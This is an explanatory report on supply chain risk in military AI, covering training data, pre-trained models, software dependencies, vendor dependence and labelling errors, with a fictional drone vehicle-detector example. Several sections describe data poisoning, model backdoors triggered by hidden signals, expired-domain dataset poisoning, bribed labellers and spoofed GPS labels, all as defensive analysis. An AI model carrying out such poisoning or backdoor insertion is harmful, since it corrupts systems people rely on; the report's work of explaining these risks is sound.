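# Supply chain risk in military AI: how failures enter through training data, models and software

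## Who supplies a military AI system, and with what

Supply chain risk in military AI is the risk that an armed force's AI system fails because of something one of its suppliers did, neglected to do or stopped doing. The AI supply chain is everyone and everything that contributes data, models, software, hardware or services to such a system. The chain is usually long, because armed forces tend to buy AI from an integrator, a firm that assembles components from other suppliers into the finished system, and the integrator has bought or downloaded much of what is inside. Upstream means towards the original source of a component, and downstream means towards the soldier or analyst who uses the result.

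Many upstream components are made for civilian markets but also used by armed forces, which makes them dual-use. A student who fixes a bug in a free image-reading program may never learn that the program is part of a targeting system.

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), points out that a single weapon system may combine several AI components, for instance for decision support, merging sensor data, recognising patterns, predicting maintenance needs and navigation. Each component brings its own suppliers, and a military may get it with a new platform, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that several systems share.

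### From raw pictures to a working model

A learned model gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The rest of this report uses an example in which the army, firms and numbers are all fictional. The army buys a vehicle detector, software that draws a box around every vehicle in a drone image and labels it with a word such as "truck" or "car". An integrator built the detector on a public pre-trained vision model and trained it on 1,000,000 images labelled by a subcontractor. The detector needs 200 software packages to run.

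The integrator first needs pictures. It can take them with drones, buy them from an imagery company or gather them from the web. The choice limits what the detector will be good at. If every picture shows dry farmland in July, the data has no examples of trucks in snow. People then label the pictures. A label is the answer attached to a training example, here the box and the word "truck", and training treats it as correct. One person spending ten seconds on each of the million images would need about 2,800 hours, or roughly seventy working weeks, which is one reason integrators hand the job to subcontractors with large workforces.

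Training turns the labelled pictures into weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. A vision model can have many millions of them. Write f(x; w) for the answer that a model with weights w produces for picture x, and y for the label on that picture. A loss function converts the gap between the two into a single number, near zero for a good answer and large for a bad one. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over all N examples small:

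L(w) = (1/N) × [loss(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + loss(f(x_N; w), y_N)]

The training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower L, then shifts the weight a small step that way. It repeats this many thousands of times, in practice using a small batch of pictures for each step rather than all of them. With a million pictures, one label contributes a millionth of the average, but it can affect a great many weights at once. The finished file holds only the net result of all these changes, so nobody can open it and find the weight that came from a particular picture.

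Most integrators do not want to pay for the pictures and computing time needed to train a model from random weights. They begin instead with a pre-trained model, which another organisation has trained on broad data, often many millions of general photographs, and which already responds to edges, textures and common shapes. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular task. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as training from random weights, generally with smaller steps. Because it starts from the publisher's weights, the detector can inherit both useful and unwanted features from them.

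The integrator then tests the detector on labelled pictures not used in training and counts the missed vehicles and false alarms. The resulting score is reliable only for pictures like those in the test set.

To package the model, engineers save the weights and their supporting components in a file that other computers can load, which is called serialisation. To run, the file needs other software packages, called dependencies. One decodes the camera's image format, for example, and another does the matrix arithmetic. Many of these packages need further packages, which is how a fairly simple product comes to have 200. Deployment installs the file and its dependencies on a computer aboard the drone, in a ground station or in a rented data centre. Updates continue for as long as the system is in use, with new weights when new vehicles appear on the battlefield and new package versions when somebody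 finds a flaw in the old ones.

| Stage | What comes out of it | Typical supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Raw images | Military units, imagery companies, publishers of open datasets |
| Labelling | Images with answers attached | Labelling firms and their contract workers |
| Pre-training | General-purpose weights | Large technology companies, AI start-ups, university groups |
| Fine-tuning | Weights for the military task | The integrator |
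| Testing | Error rates | The integrator, a military test unit or an outside laboratory |
| Packaging | A file that loads, and a set of dependencies | The integrator, with formats and packages from open-source maintainers |
| Deployment | A running system | The integrator, with cloud and hardware companies |
| Update | New weights and new package versions | The integrator, the model's publisher and the package maintainers, each on its own schedule |

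### Six parts of the chain

The same contributions can also be sorted by kind. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from eight national cyber agencies, divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Australia issued the guidance with Canada, Japan, New Zealand (whose National Cyber Security Centre is NCSC-NZ), Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Software covers anything used over the system's life, such as development frameworks and libraries. Hardware includes graphics processors and chips made specially for AI. Services range from hosting a customer's data to developing and managing the entire system.

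In the hypothetical detector, the million labelled images are data, the public vision model is a model and the 200 packages are software. The labelling subcontractor fits two headings because it sells a service and delivers data. How much comes from outside depends on the buyer. NCSC-NZ and its partners wrote for both organisations that develop AI in-house and those that outsource everything except the training data.

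The rest of this report covers data, models and software. The agencies judge that most risks to AI hardware and infrastructure mirror those of conventional computer systems, for which there are long-established security practices. AI differs most from older systems in its data and models, and both reach a working machine through software. Services are included when they deliver data, models or software.

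Tracing a component to its source requires records. Provenance is the record of where a component came from and who changed it. A bill of materials lists a system's components and their sources, and is abbreviated SBOM for software and AIBOM for AI. The eight agencies want organisations to require both, among many other safeguards.

### How commercial the chain has become

Published US sources show how far an armed force now relies on civilian AI firms. In December 2025 the Department of Defense, which also uses the name War Department, opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. According to the War Department (2025), every tool on the platform is cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers controlled unclassified information, and Gemini on the platform checks its answers against Google Search. Google Cloud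 (2025) says the product combines its authorised commercial cloud, its models and its AI agents, and is available to 3 million civilian and military personnel. The department therefore got a model, the computers it runs on and a live search service from one company in a single purchase.

The platform grew quickly, passing one million users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) put the total above 1.6 million in June 2026. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the most recent figure, from the Pentagon's top AI officer. Because the earlier figures count everyone who had ever used the platform rather than one week's users, the series if anything understates the growth. All the figures are the department's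 own. Meanwhile, two more suppliers had joined Google, and *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) describes the addition of OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government.

Most of this is office work. The department intends ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy unclassified tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Goussac and Boulanin exclude such support functions from their definition of a military AI capability, which is limited to the planning, preparation and conduct of operations. A reader could learn little about weapons or intelligence from GenAI.mil alone.

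On 1 May 2026, the War Department announced that eight companies would deploy their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026). Oracle was added some hours after the first seven (Breaking Defense, 2026). The networks are designated Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7. The department expects the models to help combine data and support decisions in complex operations. Their day-to-day use is less clear, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted at the time.

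The department calls all eight firms "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but they supply different things. OpenAI is known for its models and NVIDIA mainly for chips, while Amazon Web Services and Oracle largely rent out computing. Reflection is a start-up backed by NVIDIA. A military user who asks one of their systems a question may be relying on several of the firms at once.

The Maven Smart System, which the military uses on its classified side, is a Palantir product that runs on other companies' language models. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that all the Maven work had moved from Anthropic's models to other vendors' "months ago". Maven users have since compared ChatGPT and Grok within the system. The product therefore kept its name and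 its integrator while a central component changed. The supplier of that component can also be unclear, since Vincent's article names xAI as Grok's supplier and Lopez's names Starshield AI.

Ukraine and the United Kingdom are also trying to buy military AI faster, and Goussac and Boulanin study them alongside the United States. Traditional procurement suits large hardware such as the F-35 fighter, which planners first conceived in the mid-1990s and which first arrived in 2011. It is too slow for software that changes every few weeks. Suppliers now range from established defence companies to small firms and, increasingly, technology companies with little defence experience. A ministry that needs to buy quickly has reason to prefer existing components, most of which come from the civilian market.

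### Error, compromise and withdrawal

An error is an accidental fault. If the labelling instructions for the invented detector don't cover tractors, some workers will mark them as trucks and others will leave them out, and the finished detector will be unreliable on farmland. NCSC-NZ and its partners distinguish such cases from hostile ones. They list matching entries from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on machine learning beside each risk, but list none for low-quality or biased data because it is "not an intentional attack".

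A compromise is a deliberate, hidden change to a component. An attacker can alter training data so that the resulting model misbehaves (data poisoning), change a model's weights directly, or put malicious code into a software package. The damage may be general, such as a lower detection rate everywhere, or it may be a backdoor, also called a Trojan. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so it can pass an ordinary test.

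An error and a deliberate compromise can look identical to whoever receives the data. If a truck is labeled "car", the entry is the same whether the worker was tired or somebody paid for the wrong label. The two differ in their pattern across many entries. Honest mistakes tend to cluster where the images are hard to read or the instructions are vague, while an attacker chooses cases that serve a purpose, and can choose ones that resemble honest mistakes.

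In the remaining kind of failure, the component works, but the military can no longer get it, or can get it only on terms it will not accept. A supplier may go bankrupt, change owners, alter a licence or come under an export ban. The buyer may also end the supply, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic after a contract dispute over limits on the use of its models. The dispute led to the firm's designation as a supply chain risk, which a federal appeals court upheld in September 2026 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). By then, on Michael's estimate in Vincent's report, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors. He said that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". A sole supplier of this kind is a point of failure, the general term for a component,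 person or supplier whose fault can make the whole system fail.

How quickly a supplier's withdrawal affects a system depends on how the component was delivered. The hypothetical army's integrator has downloaded the public vision model, so the detector would keep working if the publisher took the model offline, but the publisher's corrections would stop. A chatbot that runs on a supplier's own servers can stop working the day the supplier withdraws it.

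## How dependence on many firms and countries creates points of failure

The Pentagon knew it depended on Anthropic, so it could look for replacements when the relationship broke down. Other points of failure lie with firms and people that an armed force has never dealt with and may never have heard of.

### Suppliers the buyer never meets

The hypothetical army has a contract with its integrator, so the integrator is a first-tier supplier. The labelling subcontractor is in the second tier. If it passes some of the work to a smaller firm abroad, that firm is in the third. The army has no contract with either subcontractor, so it has no right to see their staff lists or inspect their offices unless the integrator wrote that right into its own contracts. The integrator may not know that the third-tier firm exists. The number of suppliers also grows quickly with each tier. If every company had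 five suppliers and none overlapped, the integrator would have 5 direct suppliers, 25 in the next tier and 125 in the one after that.

Organisations see even less of the supply chain when they buy a finished service. If they send questions to a vendor's model over the internet, they see the answers, but the vendor controls the training data, the servers and the timing of updates. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by the British innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, a cyber security centre at Oxford University, reports that 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, in sectors that included defence, so the figure probably represents 14 people. Specialists evidently recognise the problem, but a survey of so few people, all of whom chose to attend a workshop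 on the subject, can't show how common it is.

A buyer who finds a weak supplier far up the chain may still be unable to change its behaviour. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary by Melina Beykou for the London defence institute RUSI, describes systems whose parts come from several jurisdictions. Their users lack the contractual leverage to demand changes, and each supplier can reasonably reply that it is only one link in a longer chain. Regulators have a similar difficulty because their rules do not apply beyond their own borders.

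### Remote staff: the Pentagon's "digital escorts"

Some of the people who make a product keep working on it after it is sold. In July 2025 ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. To work around this rule, Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands on the foreign engineers' behalf.

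An engineer in China would accept a support request and meet an escort on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or installing a fix, and sent the commands. The escort then pasted them into the federal cloud. Microsoft could therefore say that its global workforce had "no direct access" to customer data or systems, and the Pentagon's IT agency described the arrangement similarly.

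Escorts are an effective safeguard only if they understand the commands, and many did not. In January 2025 a Microsoft contractor advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a secret-level clearance, but technical skills were only preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if a script had a harmless name but did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". Under US government guidance on escorted maintenance, escorts should be technically qualified as well as cleared.

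The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, just below classified, including material that directly supports military operations. The department cleared the tools on GenAI.mil at Level 5. ProPublica's reporting covered cloud maintenance in general rather than AI, but an AI model running on such servers would depend on the same engineers and escorts.

Subcontracting had made the arrangement harder to see. Microsoft first found escorts through the defence company Lockheed Martin and later through staffing firms. One of those firms had a team of about 50 that handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, said he "probably should have known about this". Microsoft maintained that it had told the government, but ProPublica obtained a security plan the company had submitted to the department, which did not mention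 foreign engineers or operations in China.

Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used the arrangement for an attack. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, considered the remaining risk minimal because of audit logs and other controls. Erickson thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Both men, however, were judging a system they had helped build. Audit logs are useful only if a reviewer can recognize the harmful command among thousands, so the lack of a known attack is only mildly reassuring.

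Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work soon after the first article. ProPublica reported that in August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to the company, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code. It also reported that the department later tightened its rules, which now bar cloud vendors from using staff in China on its systems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026) began in March 2026, after Congress required an audit of access from "countries of concern".

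### What a supplier's government can demand

A government can order people and companies on its territory to hand over data, alter a product or stop delivering it, and an engineer with no wish to harm a customer may have little choice but to comply. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces. In a letter to Hegseth about the escorts, Senator Jeanne Shaheen also cited China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 as a source of wider powers to demand access. Because such a demand can be secret, a supplier may promise loyalty in good faith and later break the promise without telling anyone.

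Governments can also cut off supply. In late 2025 China restricted exports of chips made by Nexperia after the Dutch government moved to take control of the firm's European business. Beykou cites the resulting disruption to carmakers, which had no part in the dispute, as a warning for AI.

In 2025, Hunted Labs, an American company that sells tools for finding risky packages, published two reports applying the argument about compulsion to free software used by the Pentagon. One, published that spring, covered easyjson, a package that helps programs exchange data in a common format and is used in software across the Defense Department. According to Red Cell Partners' *Hunting for Malicious Threats in Open Source Code*, developers in Moscow who work for the Russian internet group VK appear to control easyjson completely, and Russian contributors made more than 85% of the recorded changes. Although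 Red Cell is an investor in Hunted Labs, it acknowledges that the code has no established vulnerabilities.

The August report was about fast-glob, which helps programs find and handle groups of files. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025), its only maintainer lives in Russia and works for Yandex, a technology company with extensive ties to the Kremlin. At least 30 pre-built Defense Department software packages contain fast-glob, and people familiar with the matter said the department's vetted repository, Iron Bank, includes it. Hunted Labs knew of no malicious code in fast-glob. The maintainer replied that he started the project before joining Yandex and that nobody had ever asked him to manipulate it.

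The two packages exposed a route into defence software. A maintainer controls what goes into the next version, and many programs include new versions without anyone reading the code. If the Russian state forced a maintainer to add harmful code, it could reach users as a normal update.

Replacing such a package can be hard because a project often inherits it through other packages. In 2023 the maintainers of Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many computers, discussed whether to drop easyjson. One maintainer thought they would not try, because they would first have to persuade all the projects that brought easyjson into Kubernetes to drop it.

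### Products made and tested for civilians

The hypothetical army built its detector by fine-tuning a public vision model. The model's publisher had tested it on everyday photographs, most of them taken from eye level in decent light by people who wanted the subject to be visible. In a drone image, a truck is a small rectangle, and its crew may have covered it with branches. The publisher's score is therefore little evidence of how well the detector finds trucks from the air, and only a test on drone images can show how much fine-tuning has helped.

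Civilian products are also designed with assumptions about where they will be used. An office chatbot can rely on a steady connection to its vendor's servers, which a unit under electronic jamming does not have. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states should keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims and should publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. The obstacles they list include a shortage of skilled staff, the opacity of some AI systems and commercial secrecy.

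Licence terms written for a general market can also cause problems. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama, a language model whose weights the American company Meta lets others download. They fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to recall weights that others had already downloaded. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters reported no resulting harm. Within days of the report, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors.

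The Chinese researchers depended on a foreign supplier, although accounts of the episode usually treat it only as a leak of American technology. They were building on weights from an American company that had not designed or tested the model for their purpose and was unlikely to answer their questions about its training data.

A hosted service gives the supplier much more control. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence. The Guardian and two partner outlets had reported in August that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's review found evidence for parts of the reporting, and the company said that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The case showed that a military unit was relying on terms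 that a civilian company interprets and enforces. No damage to Israeli operations is publicly known. The Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article, which would have given it weeks to adapt before Microsoft disabled the services.

To get both the permanence of a downloaded model and the support that comes with a hosted one, a military must either secure them by contract or keep its own copy and employ staff to maintain it.

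### When many systems share a few components

Each additional component adds to the chance that something in a system is bad. Suppose that an attacker has compromised each of the detector's 200 packages with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. This input is invented, because nobody knows the true rate. The chance that a given package is clean is 0.999, and the chance that all 200 are clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore

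1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

If each package has a 0.1% risk of being compromised, the risk that the product contains at least one compromised package is almost one in five. The per-package figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.01% per package, the product's risk falls to about 2%, and at 1% it rises to about 87%. The calculation also includes compromises that have no effect on how the detector finds trucks.

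If compromises are independent, knowing that one package is compromised does not change the probability that another is. Compromises of real packages are seldom independent, because one person may maintain several packages. Suppose that 20 people maintain the 200 packages, ten each, and that an attacker has a 0.1% chance of taking over each person's account. Each package is as risky as before, but the chance of at least one compromise drops to 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, and each account takeover compromises ten packages together. The average number of compromised packages is 0.2 in both cases.

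Recent attacks have spread this way. Microsoft (2026) described malware in packages from the US software company Red Hat. The malware republished other packages belonging to the same compromised maintainer, with forged provenance records. According to RUSI, attackers in the 2025 Shai-Hulud campaign began with a handful of widely used packages and eventually compromised as many as 25,000 projects. Google (2026) judges that very large campaigns against open-source software grew significantly in 2025 and early 2026, and it expects imitators.

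For an armed force, clustering matters most when one system is supposed to check another. Suppose the army buys a second vehicle detector from a different integrator, runs both on every picture, and each misses 1% of trucks. If the misses are independent, the probability that both detectors miss the same truck is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if both integrators started with the same public vision model, and all the misses come from a blind spot in that model, both detectors miss the same trucks. Together they then miss one truck in 100, which is no better than one detector alone.

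Most real pairs would fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that the shared model causes both detectors to miss a truck, and q the chance that one of them misses it for reasons of its own when the shared model is not at fault. Then

chance that both miss = c + (1 − c) × q²

with q set so that each detector still misses 1% of trucks overall.

| Share of each detector's misses caused by the shared model | Chance that both miss the same truck |
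|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| One tenth | 0.11% |
| Half | 0.50% |
| All | 1.00% |

Suppose two detectors each score 99% and are built on the same model. Even if that model causes only a tenth of each detector's misses, both fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their errors were independent. An army that tests each detector separately will not notice, because each still scores 99%. To detect the problem, it has to run both on the same pictures and count the misses they have in common.

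Shared components do have advantages. More than 5,000 projects use fast-glob, and programmers download it about 70 million times a week, so many people have reason to report its faults. If each project wrote its own version, the faults would be more varied and probably more numerous. Sharing a component makes failures rarer but larger, and armed forces have more reason than most buyers to fear large failures because an enemy can choose when to cause them.

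### Is foreign origin the danger?

US policy has tended to treat foreign influence as the problem. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) ruled out buying hardware or software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence" that puts a mission at risk. Hegseth wrote the same month that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain or access the department's systems. But in August his department told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might still be an acceptable risk, depending in part on their country. A Microsoft manager who negotiated the original arrangement said that hiring only US citizens would have made moving to the cloud prohibitively expensive. He also recalled that when he asked a federal official whether only US citizens had worked on the code in an IBM product, the official could not say for certain.

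Anchore (2025), a software security company, argues that the two Russian packages give little cause for alarm. The organisation behind easyjson gives its location as Russia, and the maintainer of fast-glob does not hide where he lives. Spies would be unlikely to disclose this. An attacker can invent a location, just as the unknown attacker "Jia Tan" invented an identity to plant a backdoor in the package XZ Utils. Companies can also hide their origins. Schneier (2022), in *Russian Software Company Pretending to Be American*, describes Pushwoosh, a Russian firm that had presented itself as American. A filter based on declared nationality is therefore more likely to catch foreigners who are honest about their origins than those who conceal them.

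Some successful attacks have come through domestic suppliers. In 2020 hackers broke into SolarWinds, an American company, and hid malicious code in an update that gave them access to thousands of networks, as Plexal and GCSCC recount. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into senior US officials' mailboxes on Microsoft's cloud and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A federal review board blamed security lapses at Microsoft and did not mention the escorts. By contrast, the escort system, easyjson and fast-glob created risks but have not been shown to have caused harm. This comparison isn't quite fair, since it includes only attacks that somebody discovered, but it shows that American suppliers are not necessarily safe.

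Anyone can read open code, which provides a further defence. The maintainers of Kubernetes keep their own copy of each dependency's source code, stay on a fixed version and review the changes before accepting a new one. A hostile maintainer in Moscow would have to get a change past that review. Most users are less careful, and reading every change in 200 packages would be a full-time job for several people. This defence does not work for AI models, because people can download open weights but cannot read them as they would read code. This is part of why Chinese open-weight models worry Western governments.

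These objections do not answer the concern about jurisdiction. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, told Nextgov/FCW that the maintainer of fast-glob "might be totally fine" but lives under a legal system he does not control. Barnes is now a president at Red Cell, so he has a stake in the company that raised the alarm. Anchore also has a commercial interest, since it advises listing and scanning packages and sells tools for doing so. Daum's point about Chinese law has no such interest behind it, and it supports Barnes's conclusion. Although an engineer's nationality is poor evidence of what he wants, his location is much better evidence of who can force him to act against his wishes.

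Location therefore deserves some weight, especially where a person has continuing access without competent supervision. The engineers in China had such access, so the escort system is the most serious of these cases, although no attack has been proven. A Russian-maintained package is a much smaller worry if the user has copied it, read the code and stopped taking updates. Hayden Smith, a co-founder of Hunted Labs, said that relying on a solo maintainer for a critical project would be extremely risky even without the geopolitics. In October 2023, one of the Kubernetes participants made a similarly ordinary complaint, that nobody seemed to be maintaining easyjson.

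### One vendor or several

Beykou considers a lack of alternatives more important than whether any particular supplier deserves trust. Emil Michael similarly regretted relying on a single model. A second vendor protects the buyer if the first withdraws, goes bankrupt or raises prices, and it makes the buyer's threat to leave credible. In a survey at a workshop held by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% said their organisations had changed vendors over problems of trust or compliance, although that is only about five of 18 people.

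The main argument for using a single vendor is that an armed force with too few people who can test AI will test one product more thoroughly than four. Each vendor also brings its own packages, subcontractors and remote staff. If two products use 200 packages each, with none in common, the chance that at least one of the 400 is compromised is about 33%, using the same invented figures as before.

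Whether adding a vendor helps depends on what the army is trying to protect. Suppose two vendors each fail 1% of the time, independently. If either can do the job alone, the army loses the capability only when both fail, which happens 0.01% of the time. If the job needs both, because one supplies the model and the other the computers it runs on, it fails 1.99% of the time. Secrecy is like the second case, because when both vendors hold the same sensitive data, a leak at either one exposes it. Doubling the vendors therefore nearly doubles the risk of a leak. An army might want several suppliers for a service it cannot do without, but only one, or none, for its most sensitive data.

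A second vendor can substitute for the first only once staff have tested its product, moved their data into a form it can use and practised switching over. The Pentagon needed months to move its classified work off Anthropic's models, even with several large vendors available. A second vendor also offers less protection if it rents the same data centres as the first or built its product from the same pre-trained model, so the army needs to ask about both before it pays for the second contract.

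## How errors and tampering enter training data

Two detectors from different vendors can miss the same trucks because both vendors trained on the same images. Vendors rarely produce all their training data themselves. The million images behind the hypothetical vehicle detector might include photographs from the web, commercial satellite images, the army's own drone footage, computer-generated scenes and a collection from another company. Each source has its own typical errors and gives an attacker a different way to tamper with the data.

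### From the source to the training set

A large web image dataset is usually a list of web addresses, each with a caption that a program copied from the page. Each user downloads the pictures separately. The captions make poor labels because people wrote them for visitors to a website. A caption such as "Our new arrival" could describe a truck or a baby. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses, and the dataset will still pair them with the original captions. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculates how cheaply an attacker could do this.

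Satellite companies have more images than anyone can look at. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*, a paper from about 2023 by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the US operator Maxar that an analyst would need 85 years to identify everything in a single day's images. Varied images are harder to get. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, collected much of its early data over Africa and the Middle East. A former official told CSIS that the data was good for clear skies and high sun over desert, but that the model's performance dropped over snow.

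A model can also learn to recognise the background instead of the object. CSIS describes a University of Washington experiment in which every wolf in the training photographs stood on snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to recognise snow, so it labelled a husky on snow as a wolf. It would have scored very well in a test on photographs from the same collection.

Without access to the satellite company, an opponent can still tamper with overhead images by repainting its own vehicles or parking decoys where the camera will pass. The false examples then reach the training set inside genuine pictures. ExecutiveGov, a US trade news site, relays a similar hypothetical scenario from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

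Some integrators label aerial images automatically by matching them with sensor records, such as the GPS positions of known objects. *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022) attributes misplaced labels to GPS errors, uneven ground, changes in the camera's height and angle, and a delay between the record and the photograph. The paper's example uses trees in Edmonton, which don't move, but a truck may drive off during the delay, leaving a box marked "truck" around an empty stretch of road. An enemy could also displace labels on purpose by transmitting false navigation signals.

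If real pictures of trucks in snow are scarce, the integrator can generate synthetic ones, but these reproduce the biases of the program that made them. If the program always renders snow as clean and white, the detector gets no training on slush. NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies advise developers to give real data more weight for this reason. Synthetic data also multiplies the effect of tampering, since someone who alters the digital model of one truck alters every picture the program makes from it.

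Purchased datasets tend to lose their context. KITTI, a set of street scenes for research on self-driving cars, marks some areas as "don't care" because they contain objects nobody labelled. A buyer who drops those marks when converting KITTI to another format will train on the areas as if they were empty. A seller, or anyone who handled a dataset earlier, can also alter it. Buyers can compare a file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the one the seller published, but NCSC-NZ points out that this catches only changes made after publication.

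The integrator then cleans the data by removing duplicates, damaged files and useless pictures. A filter that removes dark or blurred images will also remove most of the night scenes. An insider can tamper with the data at this stage by deleting every picture of one type of vehicle. This is harder to detect than most tampering because it leaves no altered image for an inspector to find.

Encryption and access controls keep outsiders away from stored data, but most of these alterations happen before the integrator has stored anything. Sherman (2025) concludes in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council study, that such standard measures do not adequately address poisoning and that developers need ways to filter the data itself.

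### Who labels military images

CSIS estimates that a satellite-image classifier needs tens of thousands of labelled images for each kind of object, down to a particular model of tank. Some of Maven's early labelling went to crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small payments and often do not know who the customer is. Colin Carroll, a former Defense Department official who worked on Maven from the beginning, said in December 2022 that it also had a team of 400 labellers working eight-hour shifts on classified and unclassified images from many sensors. He said no other programme in the department was "even remotely looking like that".

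Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, but an armed force cannot show them classified pictures, and some material, such as radar images, may need trained experts. The car company Tesla instead built its own labelling department. Andrej Karpathy, who then ran its computer vision work, said that labellers "are quite literally programming the autopilot". If he is right, labellers have much of a programmer's influence over the product, though they are usually vetted less and paid much less.

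*xView* (2018) describes a dataset of satellite images, with 60 kinds of object, labelled by a private crowd working in a single facility. The workers received detailed guidelines and training online and in person, and their labels were checked several times. The guidelines required a separate label for every object in a cluster, but some workers still drew one box around the whole group. Drawing one box around six trucks would be a serious error for an army that needs to count vehicles.

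Labelling contracts also determine who can inspect the labelled data. If a contractor owns the data, the military may be unable to audit it or pass it to one of the contractor's competitors. A senior Pentagon executive told CSIS that they spent more time negotiating data rights and sharing agreements than on anything else. Craig Martell, then head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, wanted the department to build its own labelled data and give it to companies to build models with.

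The obvious way to tamper with labels is to bribe or recruit a labeller. Having several people label each image is a good defence. If an attacker has bribed one labeller in a hundred and one person labels each image, the attacker controls 1% of the labels. If three people label each image independently and the majority decides, the attacker needs at least two of the three, which happens for about 0.03% of images. That still leaves about 300 images in a million under the attacker's control, and the integrator pays for three labels per image instead of one.

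Majority voting also helps with accidental mistakes. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), a study of crowd labelling after disasters, cites an earlier comparison of 25 annotators in which a majority vote did better than independent review by experts. But voting cannot correct a mistake that all the workers make, as they might when labelling tractors if the instructions don't mention tractors.

### How many labels are wrong

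The best-known measurement of label errors is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged examples whose labels looked doubtful, and five crowd workers then reviewed each one, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. The workers found that about half of the flagged labels they reviewed were wrong. Across the ten sets, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the examples the program did not flag.

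Those tests mostly asked for one label per item. Vehicle detectors and the people who label their training data have a harder job, because they must find every object in a picture. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had crowd workers re-label four standard detection datasets. Some marked everything that might be an object, others drew boxes around the marks, and at least eleven people then judged what each box contained. Experts also searched a sample of images for objects missing from the original labels.

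| Dataset | Contents | Kind of error | Rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Wrong label | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Photographs | Wrong label | 5.8% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | Wrong label | 10.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Cityscapes | Street scenes | Object not labelled | 11.1% | Penquitt and colleagues |
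| COCO | Everyday scenes | Object not labelled | 13.1% | Penquitt and colleagues |
| Pascal VOC | Everyday scenes | Object not labelled | 18.6% | Penquitt and colleagues |
| KITTI | Street scenes | Object not labelled | 41.5% | Penquitt and colleagues |

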